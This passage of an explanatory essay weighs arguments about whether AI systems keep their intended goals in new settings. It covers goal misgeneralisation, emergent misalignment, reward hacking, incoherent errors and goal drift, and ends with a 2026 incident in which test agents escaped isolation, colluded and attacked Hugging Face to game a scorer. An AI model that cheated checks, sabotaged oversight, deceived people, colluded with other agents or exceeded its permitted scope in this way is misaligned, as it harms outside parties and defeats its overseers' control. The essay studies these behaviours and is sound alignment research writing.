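The free-parameter argument supports premise 6, that the goals a system carries into new domains need not be the intended ones. It assumes premises 4 and 5, that the system carries some goal with it. A satnav's destination is also a free parameter, and the driver sets it by typing in an address. So the fact that skill leaves the goal open does not show that a skilled system brings its own.

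Soares could answer that a model that follows its prompts does carry an objective with it, which is to follow those prompts, and that training may have instilled a slightly different one. That is possible, but whether it happens depends on training, and we can't tell from the image of the well.

Yudkowsky also makes the stronger claim that greater capability will actively break the good behaviour developers trained into a system. He argues that staying in operation helps with almost any aim, and that a better reasoner will see that accepting shutdown gets in the way. He compares the developers' task to training a system that understands arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. They might manage it for the problems they trained on, but he expects the exception to break on new ones. The comparison works only if the system has a lasting aim that shutdown would interfere with.

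In 2022 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues split the threat into three claims that a reader can accept or reject separately. The first is that an AI's abilities will spread to many fields, perhaps all at once and perhaps in a sudden jump. The second is that the alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition. The third is that people will be unable to step in to prevent the transition or to align the system. Someone who expects abilities to spread slowly can therefore accept much of Soares's reasoning and still think there will be time to react.

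### People and contraception

Soares and Yudkowsky's one real example of a process that produced general intelligence is natural selection. It favoured human ancestors only for their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of their genes they passed on, directly or through relatives. But the people it produced like sweet food and sex rather than wanting fitness itself. Early humans could not have reasoned about genes, so for a long time this made little difference. People today understand genes, and they still eat for pleasure and use condoms.

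Soares points out that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but don't want to replace their enjoyment of a good meal with calculations about reproduction. The Goodfire essay gives a similar pair of examples. Adrenaline helps someone who meets a tiger but hurts someone taking a mathematics test, so people try to stay calm in tests. Their desire for sex also leads to fewer children than it used to, but most people see no need to change that.

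Yudkowsky argues that an AI's alignment could hold through a long period of growing ability and then fail in several ways at once. He uses human history as an analogy. People were still serving genetic fitness when they took up farming, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year expansion. They stopped later, when contraception and many other technologies arrived quickly and many of the old conditions disappeared together.

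### Is evolution like training?

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human abilities jumped but thinks the cause was peculiar to evolution. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change. In other animals, nearly everything an individual learns dies with it. Pope attributes the jump to human culture, which let some of what people learned survive them. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times as fast through culture as through genes.

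AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. Pope says that to repeat the human case, they would have to build an inner learner whose training signal is unrelated to what people want, give it around a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. In practice, they put most of their computing power into one large run. Pope thinks AIs that do AI research or gather their own training data could still cause a fast jump, but he expects it to be less abrupt and to leave developers time for experiments.

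Pope's second objection is to Soares's contraception example, which treats ancient people as the training and modern people as the deployment. Pope replies that every person learns throughout life from rewards and mistakes, so a modern human is a fresh training run in a different environment. On this view, the example shows that the same learner acquires different wants in a different world, but not what a trained system does when it meets new inputs.

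Yudkowsky anticipated such objections and thinks it unwise to set aside the only known case in which an outer process produced general intelligence. But a single case is weak evidence if its outcome had causes that AI training lacks, and Pope names some.

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor comparison and proposes a better one. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns during life and drives to guide that learning, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sugar that grows with hunger. She tests them in Africa, finds that they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are eating ice cream, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking Ozempic to weaken the appetite she gave them. Ev stands for the future programmers who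 write an AI's drives, and her careful design did not prevent surprises.

The story has no wasteful outer process, so Pope's first objection doesn't apply to it. The story is consistent with his second objection, because the modern people in it learn new wants from old drives. Its lesson therefore applies mainly to an AI that keeps learning from rewards while it works, and less to one whose network stays fixed.

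Ev also had cruder tools than developers do. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that genes can attach a drive only to simple signals, such as a taste on the tongue, which new inventions easily imitate. Developers may be able to state a goal in concepts, even in plain English, and concepts apply to unfamiliar cases much more reliably than tastes do. Byrnes takes this plan seriously but leans pessimistic, because nobody has ever fixed a learned concept as a mind's permanent goal and observed the result.

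### Have people abandoned fitness?

Katja Grace and Jacob Cannell dispute the example of human evolution. In Byrnes's summary, they answer that humanity has not died out, most people still want children and have some, and human descendants may one day settle other planets, which would spread human genes further than ever. On this view, evolution has done fairly well at spreading human genes, which should encourage AI developers.

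Their opponents can point to birth rates, which in most countries are well below the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keep a population steady. They can also note that nobody spends their life savings on the chance to be a sperm donor, as someone who cared about genetic fitness above all would. These facts show that people don't pursue fitness as a goal. But Grace and Cannell are talking about results, which can be good even if nobody aims at them.

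Byrnes thinks there is no answer to whether Ev should be happy, because she is fictional and readers can give her any aim that would have led to the same design. If people one day replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, an Ev who wanted DNA would be horrified, while one who wanted heredity of any kind might be delighted. Natural selection itself has no intentions to violate. The human case shows that selecting for a result need not produce a desire for it, but how bad that mismatch is depends on what someone wanted. In an AI's case, someone will want something quite definite.

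### Many drives instead of one objective

People are also a poor example of a single objective that accompanies competence into every domain. Ev's humans have many drives, and each depends on circumstances. Sugar, for example, appeals more to hungry people. The drive to explore once led people into new territory, and now it also leads some of them to stay indoors and play games. A person who enters a new profession brings all these drives along, and which of them matters changes from hour to hour.

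Some human drives still work in new environments. Another commenter pointed out that people still avoid pain and injury, even though newer dangers such as cars have replaced many of the old ones. The commenter expected a strongly trained rule against killing people to last equally well in an AI. But the aversion to pain protects people less from cigarettes, because the worst damage from smoking is painless.

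People even use some of their drives to weaken others. Someone who takes Ozempic reduces her hunger because she cares about her health or her looks, not because she wants to pass on more genes. This fits the Goodfire essay's claim that a mind revises its desires according to its other desires. The human case supports premise 6 and gives some support to premise 4, since people bring their own wants to every task. It is evidence against premise 5 unless a loose bundle of drives counts as one end.

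### Is it easier to judge an outcome than to reach it?

Beren Millidge (2024) argues the opposite of Soares in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He reasons that knowing which outcomes are good is easier than bringing them about, so an AI's understanding of human values should extend further than its abilities.

Much of Millidge's case rests on how developers train language models. They often build a reward model, which scores a language model's answers as a person would. This model can be a small addition to a large network, and it works even though developers spend little effort on it. Millidge infers that the large network already represents most of what matters, because the text it learned from is full of people discussing their values. He also argues that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, as with mathematical proofs. Children know what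 they want, and object when they don't get it, years before they can do much about it.

His remaining reason is that a judge who is unsure about an outcome can treat it as bad and lose little, while someone who has to act in an uncertain world cannot succeed by refusing whenever they are unsure.

Byrnes uses himself as an example. He does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. If people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things that neither they nor the AI can yet do.

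Judging a plan against one's goals is easiest when somebody describes its outcome. Otherwise, one has to predict the outcome, which in a new field takes the same forecasting skill as making the plan. For example, a hospital manager who hates long queues may not recognise a rota that will cause them.

Reward models have also done worse than Millidge's argument suggests. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested them on 69 changes between the training data and the test data. By default, the reward models did not learn to judge whether an answer followed instructions, and they tended to favour answers that resembled ordinary internet text. Methods that used the models' internal representations did better but still often failed. Today's models are much stronger, so the result is a warning about the method and may not describe current systems.

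Soares would object that Millidge's argument is about whether an AI understands human values, while the dispute is about whether it wants to act on them. People, for example, understand genetic fitness but do not make it their goal. Soares never predicted that a capable AI would fail to understand human values, and he says that good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way. Millidge partly concedes the point, writing that he does not completely understand how developers instil values in an agent that acts partly from trained habit. He also warns that an agent which optimises hard against a weaker reward model may find outcomes that the model wrongly scores as good.

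Good behaviour is closer to a goal than to an ability, and experiments can test whether it spreads after training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two OpenAI models with the same amount of computation. For one of them, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. That model did better than the other on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and safety, and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Its gains were statistically significant on 30 tests, and it did significantly worse on 3.

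In a stricter version, all the extra conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. This is good evidence for Millidge's side when only the subject is new. But the two models were about equally able, so the comparison doesn't test Soares's prediction of failure when ability increases sharply. The researchers also work for the company whose models they tested.

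### Who is watching?

Byrnes thinks that each side is right about a different kind of AI. Intellectual progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that others can build on them. If a group of mathematicians spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has told them anything new, because they can sense which ideas are coherent. A chess program can select good moves because the rules determine who has won, and a proof checker can similarly test formal proofs in mathematics, but law and military strategy have no comparable test.

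Pope's account of culture covers how people pass on ideas, and he notes that language models do this well too. He also expects an AI to need new data before it can master a new field. Byrnes answers that mastery also depends on how well the learner uses the data, because some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements, and a lot of good evidence sits in published papers that nobody has analysed properly.

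In early 2025 Byrnes wrote that no publicly available model had all three ingredients to any significant degree. Models produced ideas, but people did most of the selecting, and models did not retain what they worked out from one conversation to the next. Models have since improved a great deal, so his judgement may already need revising.

A system with all three ingredients changes its own circumstances, because every discovery gives it options that its training never included, as new technology did for Ev's humans. Its skill can keep up, because testing ideas works in biology as well as in physics, but there is no equivalent test for its motives. Millidge's side imagines an AI with people still checking each step and giving feedback on each new option, while Soares's side imagines one that has gone through many rounds of discovery by itself.

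Byrnes expects people to stop being involved at every step, because a system that can run the whole cycle alone will be far more useful than one that waits for them. He thinks it may be possible for an obedient AI to apply its inventiveness only to its task, and never to finding new ways of satisfying its own drives, but that this can't be assumed by default. One commenter was more optimistic about gradual progress, since methods that work on one model should work on a slightly better one. Byrnes replied that abilities can grow enormously with no new model to inspect, as human abilities have since the Stone Age.

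### What evidence would settle the dispute?

It is nearly a matter of logic that one set of skills can serve many objectives, and Millidge could accept this. The rest of the argument is mostly about how training behaves, and some of it is easy to test. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, or 88 pairs. Researchers can take any pair, apply the advance, and measure whether the technique works less well. He expects some interference that ordinary engineering can fix. But the advances on his list are fairly modest, such as a better choice of model size or computing with less precise numbers, so good results for all 88 pairs would not reassure someone who fears a much larger change.

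Soares says he could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his picture, or if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He can't say in advance which levels, but hopes to recognise them when he sees them. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, which he calls an inconvenient property of his view.

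Byrnes's account suggests an experiment in which researchers leave a system alone with an open problem in a closed environment and check after a month whether it has learned things that nobody taught it. If it has, they could offer it choices that did not exist when it started and compare its preferences with those it was trained to have. Byrnes supports such tests but doubts that they can give high confidence. He notes that he has watched people all his life and can examine his own mind directly, yet still has no idea what humanity will want in the distant future.

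## What do trained systems pursue in settings they were not trained for?

Several groups have run smaller versions of the experiment that Byrnes's account suggests. They train a system in one setting, then change the setting and observe what it pursues. Their results bear on premise 5, the claim that a single goal directs a system's behavior wherever it is competent, and on premise 6, the claim that this goal may differ from the one its developers intended.

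A courier who moves to a new city might still deliver parcels to customers, or she might only collect signatures, like the courier whose firm paid her to collect them. She might pursue a different goal each day, or she might get lost. The table lists these four outcomes for any system.

| Ability in the new setting | What the system pursues there | Bearing on premises 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | The intended goal | Supports 5, counts against the stronger form of 6 |
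| Holds | Another goal | Supports 6, and also 5 if the goal is the same in every setting |
| Holds | No stable goal | Counts against 5 |
| Fails | Unclear | Very little, because a system that achieves nothing could have been aiming at anything |

### The coin at the end of the level

The first clear cases of a system keeping its abilities but pursuing a different goal came from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from left to right past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and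 ran to the end.

An agent that runs to the end will often touch the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time, and the trained agent did so only 3.63 percentage points more often. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the difference.

The scoring was correct, but on every training level, going right earned exactly as many points as going for the coin, so the agent's goal was a "free parameter" in Soares's sense.

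A little variety in training largely solved the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably on new ones. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere, so they kept both the ability and the intended goal. But developers can only use this remedy if they know which feature to vary, and sometimes they need to vary it a lot. In a maze game, agents trained with the cheese near the upper right corner kept heading for the corner unless the area where the cheese could appear in training was quite large.

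Sometimes training doesn't settle which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both choices fit its training, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the researchers meant the goal to be lines.

Another agent earned points for opening chests, which required keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. It treated collecting keys as a goal in itself, much like the language model that still picked up the key after the locked door was gone.

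#### A goal or a habit?

"Go right" might be an objective, or it might be a habit like the memorised turns. Langosco and colleagues proposed a test that estimates, from a system's path, the probability that it is heading for some location rather than producing moves without any target. On a small grid, this probability was over 99.9% for a system that kept returning to the place where its goal used to be. It was about 7% for a system that had memorised one path and started from somewhere else. The test can therefore distinguish a system with the wrong goal from one repeating memorised moves, but like other measures based on behaviour, it can't show whether the system forecasts anything.

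A further experiment suggests that the CoinRun agent did not choose its moves by ranking outcomes. Its training method produces a "critic", which estimates how well things are going, and an "actor", which picks the moves. When the researchers made the wall at the end passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. An agent that steered by the critic would have stopped there, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got that far. Even in this tiny system, the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

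Langosco and colleagues say they did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, meaning a learned search with its own objective. Their agents support premise 6 for wanting in Soares's behaviourist sense. The agents are weaker evidence about planners, and a new CoinRun level is only a new instance of a familiar task.

Systems that plan might do worse in unfamiliar settings than systems that don't. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a world model and a learned ranking of outcomes. If the ranking is biased, better forecasts only help the system reach the wrong outcomes, so an improvement that normally makes systems more reliable could make this one more harmful.

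### Bad advice and bad characters

Settings that are new to a language model are hard to find because its training text covers so much. Researchers have therefore changed one narrow part of a model's training and looked for effects elsewhere. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when Betley's team trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. So the flaws in the code were not enough to cause it, and the apparent reason for writing them mattered.

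In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 unrelated questions and counted answers as misaligned only if they showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice showed no such effect.

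Wang and colleagues got similar results when they used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so the model was not copying anyone's malicious text. They suspect that training strengthened something already present in the model.

Researchers looked for the source of the misbehaviour with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into separate features that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled it. The top feature is usually active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others respond to sarcasm. Amplifying the top feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of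 some retrained o3-mini models.

Wang and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model learns many characters from human text, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, who also have other bad habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found more evidence for this in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

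#### Does a character have a goal?

A model that behaves like a villain whether the subject is cars, money or politics carries something from one domain to another. This fits premises 4 and 6, as well as Amodei's view that training mostly selects among humanlike characters. It is less clear that the villainous character has a goal, as premise 5 requires.

Models trained on narrow data misbehave only some of the time in other fields. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on narrow data about medicine, finance or sport gave misaligned answers to 168 questions from other fields 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varied from question to question, and that they could use the model's activity before the narrow training to partly predict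 which questions would bring it out. The kind of misbehaviour also depends on the training data. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained to give bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

The same sort of generalisation can occur without malice. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes models that learned facts from a particular century and then reasoned about other subjects as if they lived in it. Living in the past isn't an objective, and a model may simply infer who is supposed to be speaking and continue in that voice. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that this explanation, the "persona selection model", does not predict how coherent the new character will be or whether that character explains everything the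 model does.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they used the same bad answers to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

It is also unclear how deep the change goes. Wang and colleagues took the model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 short steps, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery but traces it largely to the length of the replies in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then well-behaved again. They conclude that the effect is much more brittle than earlier work implies. However, *Conditional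 misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour until some feature of the context triggers it.

A lasting objective should be harder to remove than this. The experiments show that character can spread from a narrow field to many others, but they mostly involve single answers, where a model has no plan to carry out or obstacles to overcome.

### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. A reward hacker scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward, whereas the CoinRun agent's reward had no flaw and the agent scored badly once the coin had moved. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats the two as closely related. It also points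 out that today's large models can reason about how they are being evaluated, which makes the problem more serious than in older systems.

Wang and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat on real programming problems. The models gave no malicious answers to the 44 test questions, but they became more deceptive, made up more facts and were more likely to sabotage oversight. Their internal feature for morally questionable characters was also more active.

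In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, they found that learning from episodes of reward hacking led to harmful responses in contexts unrelated to the training, as with insecure code and bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues found a narrower spread, but the two teams used different models, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

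One explanation is Christiano's prediction that models will come to want reward, or something that went with it in training. A model that wanted to pass every check would benefit from sabotaging oversight, and that want would be a carried objective, which would satisfy premise 5. The persona account is a rival explanation, since a character who cheats at programming would plausibly lie elsewhere too. It explains the made-up facts better, because these need not help a model pass anything.

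Researchers could separate the two readings by giving such a model tasks where only honesty scores well and making this clear to it. A model trying to score well would then be honest, while a model playing a dishonest character would sometimes lie anyway.

### Do stronger models fail more consistently?

If an AI pursued the wrong goal everywhere, its failures should have a pattern. In an essay, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that AI failures would have one. He wrote that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet and are still "a hot mess" of inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour. He and his colleagues later tested the idea on AI systems.

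Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave each model the same question at least 30 times. If it always picks the same wrong answer, the error is consistent, and statisticians call this bias. If it picks different wrong answers, the error is variance. The total error is

error = bias² + variance

and the researchers call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Their models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming, and questions about safety.

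In all these tasks, the models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. In larger networks, bias shrank faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it through a long series of steps.

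"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. The accompanying blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

#### What the measure leaves out

Error-incoherence is easy to misread because, on a single pass-or-fail test, a better model always looks less coherent. Suppose a model writes the same program many times and passes the test in a share p of the attempts. On the squared measure that Hägele and colleagues used for programming, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is p. A model that always fails scores 0, and one that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9.

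*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar complaint. A system that hardly ever fails could score very high for incoherence just because its few errors are random, and it could still be dangerous to anyone whose interests it opposed. A rock would count as extremely coherent because it always does the same thing. The critic also argues that in most of the experiments consistency stayed the same or rose as models got larger. In a reply, the researchers agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured.

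The calculation can't explain the effect of longer reasoning on the same question, because long and short attempts were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, which is that a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the result is due to the questions rather than the models.

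In most of these tasks, the models were also meant to answer correctly, and they presumably had that goal on every attempt. A courier who takes a different wrong turn each day may still be aiming for the same destination, so such errors are mainly failures of ability. The safety questions bear more directly on the dispute about goals. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it answered differently nearly every time. A model with a settled wish to keep running would probably answer more consistently, though some of the differences may have been only in wording.

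Hägele and colleagues make an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing. They think the goals in their own tasks had little wrong with them, but they worry that with the wrong reward, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve, because the models will get better at pursuing what the training rewarded.

Experiments on goal drift test more directly whether a model keeps a goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), all the agents strayed to some degree from the goal in their prompt when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure from competing goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), more recent agents were good at keeping to their instructions to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits, but they often drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. They seemed to infer their goal partly from what had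 come before, which is consistent with an objective supplied from outside the model. The paper notes that agents' inability to stick to a goal for long has so far limited the danger from deceptive ones, so better adherence also brings risk.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents pursued one aim for days. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through cybersecurity tests and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

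About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that the investigators call highly persistent, and about 5% were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The test makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the permitted route. The instructions told the agents to use only that route and warned that any other would fail. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway.

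Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents hoped to find records of other runs of the same tests there. Many were already confident that their own task was impossible, so a legitimate solution would have been no use to them. Fewer agents also took part after the break-in produced nothing that would help fool the scorer, although many runs had ended by then too. This suggests that the agents valued the attack only as a means.

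If this reading is right, the agents kept the task's objective in a setting the designers had not intended, where the task had no solution and other agents were there to help. They also returned to the same target after each obstacle, as Soares would expect.

#### Three readings of the incident

The agents' instructions restricted how they could pass the test. They discussed this restriction at length and then worked around it. One could say they pursued a supplied objective too far, but they pursued only the score and dropped the part of their assignment that concerned the method.

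The agents may have dropped that part and not the other because they still aimed to pass checks, as they had in training. If so, they should show the same aim in fields unrelated to computer security. The incident is poor evidence on whether they would, because every agent had the same kind of task.

The agents' loyalty to one another is harder to fit into either account. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because it would help the group's research and because they tended to help their "peers". Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by this "rational sacrifice". An agent that cared only about its own score should not have volunteered, though the sacrifice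 was often small because recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. A persona could explain this, since people in stories and in life make sacrifices for their group. But an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, and they may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions.

The investigators had six days and more data than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their account may therefore be too generous about the agents' motives, or may make the agents look better coordinated than they were.

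The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to check whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. That might show whether the agents had learned to pass checks, to help other agents or just to persist. Changing the research model's task halfway through could show whether it kept trying to fool the old scorer, but the investigators could not run the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.
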